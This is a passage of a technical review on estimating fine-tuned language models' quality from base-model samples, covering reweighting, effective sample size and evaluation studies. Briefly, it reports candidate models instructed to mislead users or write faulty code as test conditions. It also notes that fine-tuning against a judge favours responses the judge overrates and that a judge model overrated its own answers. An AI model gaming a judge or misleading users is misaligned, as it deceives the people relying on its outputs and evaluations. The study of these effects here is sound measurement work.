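| Base pass rate | Pass rate, KL penalty | Effective size, n = 10,000 | Pass rate, chi-squared penalty | Effective size, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.96% | 1,001 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 99.6% | 101 | 10.9% | 5,025 |
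| 0.1% | 95.7% | 11 | 1.1% | 9,092 |

When passes are rare, the chi-squared penalty keeps the old sample useful mainly by preventing most of the improvement. No penalty avoids this tradeoff, because raising the pass rate from p to q makes E[w²] at least q²/p.

As long as no weight has reached zero, linear weights improve every outcome that correlates positively with the reward on base responses. In that range, λ is the mean reward, and the gain in any measured outcome is its covariance with the reward, divided by c. The guarantee no longer holds once c is small enough for some weights to reach zero. Exponential weights don't provide this guarantee. In the earlier example with worthless top responses, quality correlated positively with the reward but still fell below the base model's level at δ = 100. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a more general lower bound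 on the improvement in true reward, and the penalty it requires depends on the strength of the correlation. They tested chi-squared and KL penalties in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and language-model fine-tuning. The chi-squared penalty often gave a higher true reward and tended to be less sensitive to its coefficient.

One common training method uses this geometry without any explicit penalty. Developers sample responses, keep the successful ones and train the model to imitate them. Russo proves that exact imitation of successes is the optimum under a chi-squared limit, and that the relative improvement in the success rate equals the chi-squared divergence. For single responses, it follows that

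effective sample size = n × (old success rate) / (new success rate)

A model that goes from 50% to 67% in this way leaves the old sample worth 0.75n fresh responses.

### Finding a good policy and measuring one

Theorists who study learning from base-model data usually ask how many rated responses it takes to find a policy whose loss is at most ε. The loss is the gap between the best possible value of the penalised objective and the policy's value. This gap equals β · KL(π ‖ π\*), where π\* is the policy that maximises the objective. Finding a policy with low loss can take far fewer responses than measuring its gain, because the objective is flat at its maximum. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shows that the loss is at most an average of the squared errors in the estimated rewards, divided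 by β. With n rated responses, reward errors shrink like 1/√n, so the loss shrinks like 1/n.

Suppose a prompt has two equally likely responses with mean ratings of 0 and 1, each rating has random error with standard deviation 0.5, and β = 1. The optimal policy gives the better response a probability of 73%, which raises the mean rating by 0.231. A learner can estimate the difference between the two means from n ratings with a standard error of 1/√n. Tilting the base model by the estimated ratings then has an expected loss of about 0.098/n, so 98 ratings are enough to reduce it to 0.001. Measuring the gain of the 73% policy with a standard error of 0.001 takes about 53,000 ratings.

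With those 98 ratings, the learned policy's mean rating still typically differs from the optimum's by 0.02, which is twenty times the loss in the penalised objective. The loss is smaller because a change in the KL penalty offsets nearly all of the difference in rating. The faster rate therefore applies to the penalised objective, not to the rating itself. The learner also does not know how good the policy is without measuring it.

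The advantage also disappears when the penalty is weak. Let K be the number of prompt–response pairs and C the largest weight of the optimum. Ji and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors, and together they put the number of ratings needed in the worst case at about

KC / (ε · max(ε, β))

When the penalty strength β is larger than the target error ε, the number of samples needed grows like 1/ε. When β is smaller, the optimal policy almost always picks the best response, so ranking errors do as much harm as they would without a penalty. The number of samples needed then grows like 1/ε², the usual rate for estimating an average.

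The formula treats responses as unrelated to one another, so K would be extremely large for text. Zhao and colleagues replace K with a measure of how complex the reward function can be. They also show that C drops out of the bound if the penalty is chi-squared, because that penalty keeps the optimum near the base model. In simulations and a test on images of handwritten digits, a less favourable base policy raised the loss under a KL penalty but made little difference under a chi-squared penalty once the sample was moderately large.

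The coverage factor C appears only because the sample is fixed. In *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026), the learner can choose which actions to try, and the number of samples it needs has no coverage factor, even if the base model gives some actions almost no probability.

With a fixed sample, the learner also has to discount estimates based on few trials. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, constructs a decision with one common action that succeeds three-quarters of the time and many rare actions that succeed half the time. The data contain about one trial of each rare action. A learner that uses the raw averages estimates a 100% success rate for many of the rare actions and, if β is small, gives them at least half of the total probability. Subtracting a penalty that is larger for actions with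 fewer trials prevents this mistake.

### Tasks with unpredictable steps

Liu's main results concern tasks in which something unpredictable happens between the model's actions, such as a user replying or a tool returning a result. In plain text generation, nothing unpredictable happens between actions, because each token is just added to the text. In that case, if the number of steps is fixed and the reward at each step is at most 1, the log weight of a whole response is at most H/β, where H is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps. If the only reward is a final score between 0 and 1, the limit is 1/β.

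Chance events remove this limit. For example, a model may face a chain of decisions where it can quit or go on, and going on leads half the time to a large payoff and half the time to the next decision. The optimum goes on more often than the base model at every decision, so each choice to go on multiplies the run's weight by more than one. Runs that miss every payoff and reach the end of the chain are rare, but their weights grow with the length of the chain.

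Liu proves that the damage follows a power law. For any event in a run of the task,

base probability ≥ exp(−2.75H/β) · (optimum's probability)^(1 + 6H/β)

At β = 6H, an event that happens in 1% of the optimum's runs happens in at least one in 16,000 of the base model's runs. At β = H, the guaranteed minimum is only one in 1.6 quadrillion. The true exponent may be much smaller than 1 + 6H/β, but the chains show that when β is at least H, it must sometimes be at least 1 + 0.045H/β.

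When β is at least 1.4H, the power law is enough, without a separate assumption about coverage, for a learner to find a near-optimal policy from base-model data with a sample size polynomial in 1/ε. The result is so far mostly of theoretical interest. At β = 1.4H, the optimal policy's probabilities stay within about a factor of two of the base model's at every step, so the fine-tuning is gentle. Liu also notes that at the simulated sample sizes, the error bounds exceed the loss from not fine-tuning at all.

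Measuring the optimum requires an even stronger penalty. A step in Liu's proof shows that the average of w^(β/(6H)) over the optimum's runs is at most 1.58. At β = 6H, this average equals E[w²], so n base-model runs are worth at least 0.63n fresh runs from the optimum. For smaller β, the proof doesn't bound E[w²], even where it still guarantees that learning is possible.

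## Experiments that evaluate language models from logged responses

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan compare 13 ways of estimating a language model's quality. Reweighting another model's old responses ranked pairs of models no better than chance, while generating fresh responses and scoring them with a cheap judge ranked about 94% of pairs correctly. The failure of reweighting is consistent with the theory, even though the reweighted samples had high effective sizes, because the original weights had already indicated that it would fail.

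### Alternatives to plain reweighting

Clipping, the simplest change to reweighting, replaces every weight above a cap c with c, which keeps the mean squared weight at or below c. It assumes that responses with very large weights matter little. For normal rewards at a KL divergence of 3.62 nats, a cap of 100 lowers the mean squared weight from about 1,390 to 25. But it removes a quarter of the new model's probability from the plain estimate, so if the responses with clipped weights have outcomes near 1, the estimate is about 0.25 too low.

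Another approach is to use the rated responses to fit a regression curve that predicts the measured outcome from the reward, then average its predictions over the new model's rewards. This assumes that a given reward corresponds to the same average outcome under both models. For a single prompt, the ideal tilt satisfies this assumption exactly because its weights depend only on the reward, but a trained network may not.

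The shape of the curve is also an assumption, and it can make the estimate much more precise or badly wrong. Suppose that rewards are uniform, that ratings have noise with standard deviation σ = 0.5, and that the analyst fits a straight line to n = 10,000 rated responses. Near the maximum reward, the line's standard error is about 2σ/√n, or 0.01, compared with 0.035 for reweighting at δ = 100. However large δ becomes, the line is about as precise as the average of n/4 fresh ratings, because ratings of mediocre responses also help determine its height near the maximum reward. But in the earlier example where the top 1% of responses are worthless, the line predicts a mean quality of 0.95 at δ = 100, while the true value is 0.36.

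Doubly robust estimators combine the two approaches. If f is the predicted outcome, the estimate is

average of f over the new model's responses + (1/n) Σ wᵢ(outcomeᵢ − fᵢ)

The second term uses the old responses to correct the predictions. The estimate is right on average if either the weights or the predictions are right.

An analyst who can run the new model can also evaluate it without importance weights, using direct scoring. The analyst generates fresh responses from the new model, has a cheap judge score them, and converts the scores into predicted outcomes with a curve fitted to rated responses. The old model doesn't need to be likely to produce the new model's responses, but the curve must still predict their outcomes accurately.

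### When assumptions about the outcome beat reweighting

Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2017), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, derive a minimax bound for this problem, the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can achieve. They treat both models' probabilities as known and the outcomes as unknown. Suppose that the average outcome of each response can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that ratings have noise variance up to σ². If prompts never repeat and n is large enough, every estimator has a worst-case mean squared error of at least

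E[w²] · (σ² + 1) / (700n)

Plain reweighting has an error of at most E[w²] · (σ² + 1)/n. Because of the factor of 700, the two expressions differ by about 26-fold in the standard error, but both depend on n and the weights in the same way. So without further assumptions about outcomes, no method can avoid the dependence on n/E[w²], the effective sample size.

The σ² in the formula comes from noisy ratings. The 1 would remain even with perfect ratings, because in the worst case one response's rating can't be used to predict any other's. The 1 disappears when there are only a few possible responses and each has many ratings. The analyst can then average each response's ratings and weight the averages by the new model's probabilities. Wang and colleagues note that regression, unlike plain reweighting, achieves the best possible rate in that setting.

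Long texts almost never repeat, so they are closer to the hard case. A good prediction of the outcome helps a doubly robust estimator, but even a perfect prediction leaves a variance of E[w²]σ²/n from the noise. For uniform rewards this is about σ²δ/(2n), the same dependence on δ as in the n/δ theorem. The straight line does better only because it uses no weights and assumes a shape, and nothing corrects its estimate if that shape is wrong.

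### Five models and 13 estimators

Landesberg and Narayan took 5,000 prompts at random from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models, and kept 4,961 after removing those with missing data. The base model, which supplied the old responses, was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and a standard instruction to be helpful. They compared it with four candidates:

- a copy of the base model, run with a different random seed
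- a larger model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters
- the base model with an instruction to imagine parallel universes and choose the response that most improves the user's life
- the base model with an instruction to confuse and mislead the user.

GPT-5 rated every response from 0 to 100, and these ratings, rescaled to 0–1, were the measured outcome. The cheap judge was GPT-4.1 nano, which cost about a sixteenth as much. The estimators used GPT-5's ratings for between 5% and 100% of the responses. The experiment's 16,250 runs covered five sample sizes and five shares of GPT-5 ratings, with 50 repetitions.

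| Estimator | Typical error of the estimated mean | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Old responses, raw weights | 0.160 | 38% |
| Old responses, stabilised weights | 0.025 | 47% |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | 0.046 | 78% |
| Doubly robust, stabilised weights and response length | 0.026 | 94.1% |
| Fresh responses, raw judge scores | 0.083 | 91% |
| Fresh responses, judge scores converted to ratings | 0.022 | 92% |
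| Fresh responses, conversion also uses response length | 0.026 | 94.4% |

The errors in the first column exclude the misleading model, while the rankings include it. Most of the improvement in ranking came from the fresh responses, since even with raw judge scores 91% of pairs were ranked correctly. Converting the scores mattered more for the estimated means, because without conversion the 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value. Including length helped the ranking because the judge tends to favour long answers.

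Doubly robust estimators also had access to fresh responses. They did about as well as direct scoring when their weights were stabilised, but much worse with raw weights. The old responses added nothing useful. With GPT-5 ratings for only 5% of the responses, direct scoring on the full set of prompts ranked 99% of pairs correctly, at about a fourteenth of the cost of rating everything.

### The high effective sample size

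Landesberg and Narayan stabilised the weights because the raw ones were uneven. They report the measured effective sample size, as a share of n, before and after stabilisation.

| Candidate | Raw weights | Stabilised weights |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the base model | 26.2% | 99.0% |
| Parallel-universe instruction | 0.6% | 95.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% |
| Misleading instruction | 0.4% | 84.6% |

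The failure of reweighting was already visible in the raw weights, although the paper concludes that reweighting failed despite a healthy effective sample size. For the three candidates that differed from the base model, the 4,961 old responses had a measured effective sample size of only 20 to 35. The paper's own checklist sets a minimum of 30% of the number of responses, and even the copy of the base model fell short of that.

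Stabilising changes the weights, so their effective size measures something different from that of the raw weights. The procedure fits the raw weights twice, once as a rising function of the judge's score and once as a falling one. It then mixes the two fits, and optionally a constant weight of 1, to minimise the variance of the estimate. There is good reason to do this if the outcome depends on the response only through the judge's score, because the relevant weight is then the ratio of the two models' score distributions, and differences in wording that don't affect the score no longer matter.

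However, minimising variance also favours weights near 1. An optional last step limits their variance to at most 1. Weights that average 1 have an effective sample size of n/(1 + variance), so any run that uses this limit will have an effective sample size of at least 50% of n, even if the two models have almost nothing in common.

If all the weights equal 1, every candidate gets the same estimate, the base model's average. This probably explains why stabilised reweighting had a small error but ranked models no better than chance. The error figure leaves out the misleading model, and the other candidates seem to have been about as good as the base model, so its average was nearly right for each of them.

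The stabilised weights could not have given the right answer for the misleading model. Their effective size of 84.6% means that they have a standard deviation of 0.43, and reweighting can shift an average by at most the standard deviation of the weights times that of the outcome. The other models scored about 0.75 on average, and an outcome between 0 and 1 with that mean has a standard deviation of at most 0.43. The weights could therefore lower the estimate by less than 0.19, but the misleading model's true average was more than 0.25 lower.

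Weights can be nearly uniform even when a sample is missing responses, as they were for the samplers that found only one of eight clusters. Landesberg and Narayan are right that this can happen, but their experiment isn't an example of it.

### What the copy shows about recorded probabilities

The copy assigns the same probability as the base model to every response, so all its weights should be 1 and its effective size should be 100%. The 26% must come from errors in the recorded probabilities. Landesberg and Narayan obtained these probabilities by sending finished responses back to a hosting service, which returned the probability of each token. They suggest that rounding, inconsistent splitting of text into tokens and random variation in the service caused the errors.

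If the errors in the log weights were normally distributed, an effective sample size of 26% would imply a standard deviation of about 1.2 nats per response. For a response of 300 tokens with independent errors, that is only 0.07 nats per token. The distribution of the copy's weights suggests instead that a few responses have much larger errors than the rest.

Errors of this size would not alone explain the results for the other candidates. If the errors were equally large for those candidates and unrelated to the true weights, they would have cut each effective sample size to about a quarter. Correcting for that would raise the effective sizes from 20–35 responses to roughly 75–135, still less than 3% of the sample. This correction is rough because the errors may well have been larger for the 405-billion-parameter model than for the copy.

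Recorded probabilities are also hard to get. At the time of the study, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not provide them for finished responses from chat models, and Landesberg and Narayan found only one reliable source of them among the hosts of open models. The weights exp(δ × reward) can be computed without recorded probabilities, but they apply only to the ideal tilt.

### The coverage bound and n/δ

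Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure with a lower bound on the standard error of reweighting. Take any set of responses, to which the new model gives total probability q and the base model p. If the ratings of these responses have noise with standard deviation of at least σ, then

standard error ≥ σ · (q/√p) · √(1 + χ²) / √n

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two models within the set. The proof keeps only the variance from rating noise, which is at least σ²/n times the set's contribution to E[w²]. That contribution is (q²/p)(1 + χ²).

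If the set includes every response, p and q are both 1 and the bound becomes σ√(E[w²]/n), the usual noise term. A smaller set can only give a weaker bound. So the bound cannot be large when the true effective sample size is high, and it cannot explain failures that occur when that size is high.

For uniform rewards at large δ, the bound nearly reproduces the n/δ result. The responses within 1/δ of the maximum reward have p = 1/δ and q = 63%, so q/√p is 0.63√δ. The weights within this set are even enough that the last factor is only 1.04. The bound is therefore 0.66σ√(δ/n), compared with 0.71σ√(δ/n) for the full noise term.

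Poor coverage in this sense was a smaller problem in the experiment. Landesberg and Narayan define the set as responses typical of the candidate, judged by how predictable their tokens are to it on average. The set contains 90% of the candidate's own responses by construction.

| Candidate | Share of old responses in the set | q/√p | Reported factor on the standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the base model | 79.6% | 1.0 | 1.9 |
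| Parallel-universe instruction | 49.4% | 1.3 | 60.5 |
| Larger model | 19.0% | 2.1 | 23.8 |
| Misleading instruction | 25.6% | 1.8 | 37.6 |

If the reported factor is the full product in the bound, most of it comes from uneven weights within the set. The candidate with the parallel-universe instruction had the best coverage of the three altered candidates but the largest factor. Many old responses were typical of this candidate, but their weights differed enormously. Recording errors also affect this measure, since the base model had 79.6% of its responses in the copy's set when it should have had 90%.

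A simulation in the same paper removes the recording errors and varies the response length. Each response is a string of independent tokens, and the new model tilts the probabilities of every token towards higher rewards. For the medium and large tilts, the share of old responses in the typical set fell from above 80% at 25 tokens to below 1% at 400. The error of reweighting grew from about 0.02 to 0.5, while that of direct scoring stayed near 0.01. But the outcome depends only on the first token, so weighting by that token's ratio alone would have been unbiased, and its error would not have grown with length. The growth in error therefore came from weighting by tokens that did not affect the outcome.

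The five real models differed in their instructions or size and did not form a graded series of tilts. No penalty kept them near the base model, and none of them corresponds to a value of δ. Their results therefore do not show at which δ a sample stops being informative about a fine-tuned model, although they do show that weights based on token probabilities can fail even when two models are about equally good.

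### The audit that one model failed

Direct scoring depends on the conversion from judge scores to ratings. Landesberg and Narayan fitted this conversion on the base model's responses, then tested whether each candidate's actual ratings differed on average from the predicted ones. They recommend 50 to 200 ratings per candidate for this test.

The copy, the larger model and the parallel-universe candidate passed the audit. The misleading model failed, as its actual ratings averaged 0.31 below the predicted ones. The cheap judge scored confusing answers too highly. Direct scoring still ranked this model last but greatly overestimated its mean. The protocol withholds such estimates when a model fails the audit.

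Two models failed a similar audit in a smaller experiment with 257 coding problems, where unit tests provided the true outcome. One had been instructed to write faulty code, and its results were 0.28 worse than predicted. The other was GPT-4o mini, which was also the judge. Its pass rate was 0.065 lower than predicted, probably because it scored its own answers too high.

Fine-tuning against a judge makes this kind of failure more likely, because over-optimisation favours responses that the judge overrates. In the example with worthless top responses, the straight line is wrong by 0.59 at δ = 100. Fifty ratings of fresh responses would easily reveal that error, with a standard error of about 0.1. But the audit needs new responses and ratings, so it can't be done with a fixed sample. Passing it also shows only that errors cancel on average. The conversion may still be wrong for particular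 groups of users or at extreme scores.

### Reweighting a few discrete choices

Reweighting is much easier when the policies differ only in a few choices, as in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*. At each turn, the health coach chooses one of eight combinations of tool and style. The log did not contain the probabilities of the original choices, so the researchers estimated them with classifiers.

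The study used a doubly robust estimator for user satisfaction and self-normalised weights for whether the tools worked. On a combined measure, always using a tool scored 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), while never using one scored 0.044. For users with low health literacy and high confidence, however, always using a tool scored worse on both satisfaction and tool results. The study had only seven users and 280 rated turns. It evaluated each turn separately, so it does not estimate how a different early choice would have changed the rest of the conversation.

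### Logs combined with a small experiment

Three methods from 2026 use additional data or a learned model instead of relying on the ratio of token probabilities. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) addresses a problem that would remain even if the text were weighted correctly. When users choose which model to use, people who like short answers may pick a concise model and also rate it more highly, so its average rating partly reflects who chose it.

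Jin and Syrgkanis supplement logged responses with a small experiment that assigns models at random, and they replay each model on stored prompts. The experiment shows how people rate a given output, and the replays show which outputs each model produces. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that these two sources are enough to determine each model's value, and that the logs serve only to reduce random error. The proof assumes that a model affects ratings only through its output, that replays match what the deployed model would have written, and that the interaction has a single round. It also covers only models that took part in the experiment, with outputs of kinds the experiment could have produced, so a newly fine-tuned model would need ratings of its own.

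They tested the method on summaries of 48 news articles by 20 models, with a language model's scores as the outcome. They simulated the users' choices and the random experiment by resampling stored summaries. They measured regret, the average loss from recommending a model other than the best one for each article. With 2,000 logged ratings and 20 experimental ones, the best method that used the logs had a regret of 0.0128, compared with 0.0170 for the experiment alone. With 200 experimental ratings, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121.

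Weighting added noise here too. In estimates of each model's average value, a doubly robust correction nearly doubled the error of the method that used only the experiment, from 0.084 to 0.161. The 20 models were assigned equally often, so 100 experimental ratings gave only about five per model.

### Matching responses by meaning

*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) replaces the ratio of probabilities with similarity in meaning. An embedding model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together. The method then weights the rated old responses so that, as a group, they lie as close as possible to a set of unrated responses from the new model. In the basic form, each new response is assigned to the nearest rated response, and a rated response's weight is the share of new responses assigned to it. In practice, the method smooths this assignment.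 It then uses the weights to correct an automated judge's predictions, as in a doubly robust estimator.

The method needs fresh responses from the new model but no new ratings and no token probabilities. It assumes that the two models' responses overlap in meaning and that the judge makes similar errors on similar texts. The second assumption could fail after fine-tuning if responses that exploit the judge look much like good ones. The theoretical error bound falls slowly when the embeddings vary in many directions. If they effectively have ten dimensions, halving the part of the bound that depends on the number of rated responses requires about a thousand times as many rated responses.

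Xiang and colleagues tested the method on human preferences, estimating how often people would prefer a model's response to a competitor's. With one way of combining automated judges, the average error for GPT-4 was 0.049, compared with 0.086 for the next best method and 0.414 for reweighting alone. The margin was smaller for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.103 against 0.125, and the results varied widely between runs. They had no token probabilities, so they used a classifier to estimate the ratios for the reweighting methods. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well those methods would have done with accurate weights.

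Both parts of the method seem to matter. In one test on a mixture of human and Claude responses, the error was 0.256 with the judges alone, 0.258 with the matched ratings alone, and 0.071 with both. With a simpler representation based on word counts, the method was best or tied for best in three of four tests.

### A learned simulator for agents

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, evaluate agents that act over many steps, such as shopping on a website. They train a simulator on old runs to predict the agent's next observation and reward. A new agent then acts in the simulator instead of the real environment. This avoids multiplying weights over many steps, but errors in the simulator can still build up across steps. The method also assumes that the old runs contain enough information about the situations the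 new agent will reach.

The simulator was tested on question answering, science tasks, household tasks and online shopping. Five of the six comparisons used five versions of one agent, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions replaced by random ones. The simulator's ranking of the versions was then compared with their real ranking. Across all six comparisons, the rank correlation ranged from 0.67 to 0.90 and averaged 0.82. Swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking of five gives a correlation of 0.90. With so few versions, the uncertainty is large, and the 95% interval for the lowest correlation runs from −0.91 to 1.

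Self-normalised reweighting matched or beat the simulator in three of the six comparisons, even though the log weights reached 35 nats. In the other three, its correlation was 0.13 or zero. Liu and colleagues consider the good results spurious and attribute them to ties between numbers too small for the computer to represent.

Adding random actions creates a graded series of increasingly careless agents, but a method can rank them well just by predicting that random actions lead to poor results. An exponential tilt moves in the opposite direction, towards responses that appear less and less often in the old data. The study also measures only ranking, so a simulator that got every gain wrong by the same amount would still receive a perfect score.

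## Experiments that compare trained models with samples from the base model

Models trained by reinforcement learning are closer to exponential tilts than the models in those evaluation studies, because training starts from the base model and often penalises distance from it. But the match is only rough. An exact tilt of a pass/fail reward would raise the odds of passing by the same factor on every prompt. In a study of an image generator, training raised the odds of a correct image about sixfold on average, but about eighteenfold on prompts that specified where objects should go.

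### Distances between trained models and their bases

In research on training from human preferences, Gao and colleagues' best-of-N policies with larger N were about 6 to 10 nats per response from the base model. By the exp(KL) rule, reweighting base-model responses to match these policies takes about 370 to 22,000 responses. Their reinforcement-learning runs moved much further from the base model, so matching those would take far larger samples.

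Studies of training on maths problems often measure KL per token instead. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compared trained and base models on the same preceding text. The KL per token was largest at the start of the response and then fell sharply. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning stayed closer to their base models than models trained to imitate written solutions did.

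Such figures show where models change, but the required sample size depends on the total change over a response. Even 0.001 nats per token adds up to 4 nats over the longest responses in the first study. If the opening accounted for nearly all of the change, one could weight each old response by its opening alone, and a modest sample would be enough. There is some support for this in one of the models, Qwen3-14B, where forcing the base model to start with a suitable opening left little for reinforcement learning to add.

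Other evidence suggests that the changes are more widespread. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the tokens whose probabilities rose most included "wait", "think" and "step", which can occur anywhere in a solution. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) used the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's, and sampled from the base model elsewhere. The two models' most likely tokens differed at about 4% of positions, and this method recovered 90.5% of the gain from training.

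Even these sparse changes make long responses impossible to reweight. Under the base model, each substituted token has a probability of at most one half, because another token is at least as likely. Each substitution therefore at least doubles the response's weight. A response of 1,000 tokens has about 40 substitutions, so its weight is at least 2^40, or about a trillion, and the corresponding KL divergence is at least about 28 nats. For a response of 100 tokens, the minimum weight is only 16. The trained model samples its tokens instead of always picking the most likely one, so its actual weights may be smaller.

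The gain in accuracy does not itself require such a large move. To raise a pass rate from p to q, a model must have a KL divergence of at least

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

In one experiment in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026), reinforcement learning raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of maths problems from 58.3% to 66.9%. The formula gives a minimum average KL of 0.016 nats for this gain. The true minimum is higher if the gain came from problems that the base model rarely solved, but much of a model's movement away from its base may still have little to do with correctness.

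### How many base images match one trained image

In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) measured how many samples from a base model are as good as one sample from its trained version. The base model was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model. The trained version learned from an automatic reward that checks objects, counts, colours and positions, with a small KL penalty. Each model generated at least 32 images for each of 398 new prompts. An image counted as correct only if it passed two automatic judges, one based on an object detector and the other on a model that answers questions about images. Three people also labelled images for every prompt.

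A single image was correct 41.2% of the time for the base model and 68.0% for the trained model. A perfect picker, which finds a correct image whenever there is one, needs 7.5 images from the base model (95% interval 5.9 to 10.0) to match one image from the trained model.

That average combines prompts with very different results. For the 319 prompts that do not specify a position, 3.9 images from the base model are enough. For the 79 that do, such as "a photo of a green laptop left of a pink pizza", even 32 are too few. People who looked through eight base-model images for each of these 79 prompts found a correct one for 52% of the prompts, while a single image from the trained model was correct for 92%.

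A practical picker also makes mistakes. When a vision model chose the best of 16 base images, the detector judge marked 58.8% of its choices correct, 9.3 points below the rate for single images from the trained model. People found a gap of 5.5 points in one check and 6.5 in another. The detector, which resembles the training reward, exaggerated the gap because it rejected correct base images more often than correct trained ones. The question-answering judge showed no gap because it accepted too many of the picker's errors. Either judge would therefore give a misleading estimate of the gain, even with exact importance weights.

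The equivalent number of base images measures how hard it is to find one correct image, whereas effective sample size measures how well the old sample can estimate how often the trained model produces correct images. Suppose training raises the pass rate from 1% to 5.8%. A perfect picker then needs about six base images to match one image from the trained model. But E[w²] for the change in pass rate is only 1.23, so the old sample can keep up to 81% of its effective size.

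### The pass rate that a tilt predicts

An exact tilt of the base model by a pass/fail reward adds the same amount, δ, to the log odds of a correct image on every prompt. When correct images are rare, this multiplies the pass rate by about e^δ, so it takes about e^δ images from the base model to match one from the trained model. Easier prompts take fewer. Bhatnagar estimated δ = 1.80 from the changes in log odds, giving more weight to prompts with more precise estimates.

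| | Predicted by a tilt with δ = 1.80 | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one trained image | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| Base images needed to match it, perfect picker | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| Variation in the shift between prompts beyond sampling noise | 0% | 69% |

This test used the base model's default settings, so the observed number is 7.2 instead of 7.5. The estimation method explains only part of the shortfall in accuracy. When Bhatnagar simulated an exact tilt and estimated δ in the same way, the prediction was 1.7 points too low, compared with 6.5 points in the real data. The shift also tended to be larger on prompts where the base model was weaker.

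The results on position prompts differ most from the prediction. The judges passed 16.1% of the base images and 78.0% of the trained ones, an eighteenfold increase in the odds. Tilting by any reward between 0 and 1 can multiply the odds of an outcome by at most e^δ, so this change requires δ of at least 2.9. The two pass rates also imply that E[w²] is at least 3.8 on these prompts. Ten thousand base images are therefore worth at most about 2,600 fresh images from the trained model. With a tilt of δ = 1.80, they would be worth at least 4,900.

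These results rule out a uniform pass/fail tilt, but the trained model could still be close to a tilt of the graded score used as its reward. Two images that both fail can have different scores, so an exact tilt of the score could shift the pass rate by different amounts on different prompts. Training also applied the KL penalty at each step of image generation instead of to the finished image, and stopped before reaching the optimum. Bhatnagar tried a formula for the pass rate that GRPO, the training algorithm, should eventually reach, but it fitted worse than the uniform shift and predicted an accuracy of 49.9%.

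Much of the change happened early in generation, as it did in the language models whose openings changed most. On 33 prompts with large gains, Bhatnagar switched models partway through the 40 steps. Using the trained model for the first eight steps and the base model for the rest kept 89% of the gain, while the reverse order kept 30%.

### Reweighting or new abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or only makes the base model's existing successes more frequent. A language model gives every text some probability, so the base model could in principle already produce any correct answer. The practical question is how rare correct answers were before training. A common measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

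Bhatnagar summarises earlier studies in which trained language models solve more problems on a single attempt, but the base model catches up when both are given many attempts. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) examined a 1.5-billion-parameter model after prolonged reinforcement learning. With 8,192 attempts at each maths problem, the base and trained models solved 1,355 of the same problems. The trained model alone solved another 5, and the base model alone solved another 56. On other tasks, with 2,048 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 31 problems that the base model did not, but failed to solve 107 that the base model did.

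The developers of that training method, however, reported that models trained for longer can solve new problems. Mittal and colleagues found higher pass@k for a 4-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning on maths. In the image study, with up to 128 tries per prompt, the trained model solved 20 prompts that the base model did not, and the base model solved 3 that the trained model did not. When given 1,024 tries on those 20 prompts, the base model solved half.

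An exact pass/fail tilt raises the pass rate on every problem, so its pass@k is never below the base model's, though the gap can close as both approach 100%. Losing 56 problems while gaining 5 is therefore evidence against an exact tilt, even though people usually cite such results to show that training only reweights the base model's outputs.

A model can solve new prompts after only a modest tilt. Suppose the base model draws a correct image once in 500 tries. A tilt with δ = 1.8 raises this rate to about 1.2%, which increases the chance of at least one correct image in 128 tries from 23% to 79%. The 20 newly solved prompts are therefore weaker evidence against a uniform tilt than the unequal shifts between prompts.

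The loss of variety may also be avoidable. The decoder that substitutes 4% of tokens had a higher pass@256 than the fully trained model. Its pass@256 was also higher than that of a mixture of whole responses from the base and trained models, when the mixture had the same single-attempt accuracy as the decoder. Most of the gain therefore does not require narrowing the model's output as much as training did.

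Mittal and colleagues separate reweighting by reward from reweighting by the base model's own confidence, which they call sharpening. Both are special cases of

π(y | x) ∝ π0(y | x)^α · exp(r(x, y)/β)

With α = 1, this is the ordinary exponential tilt. With α above 1 and no reward, it only makes already likely responses more likely. On easier problems, sharpening without training could match reinforcement learning. On competition problems, it did worse than ordinary sampling, while reinforcement learning did consistently better. Training a model to sharpen itself was unstable. One model's accuracy peaked at 63.5% and ended at 19.6%, because shorter responses have higher probabilities and training pushed the model towards them.

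Accuracy and stability improved as β fell, which gave the reward more weight. The reward therefore matters, but these results don't show that training does more than reweight the base model's outputs, because tilting the base model by reward is itself a reweighting.

### Predicting a trained model from other trained models

If trained models are tilts, they should combine in a predictable way. Suppose that π₁ and π₂ are exact tilts of π0 for two different rewards, with the same β. The tilt for the combined reward a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ is then proportional to

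π0 · (π₁/π0)^a₁ · (π₂/π0)^a₂

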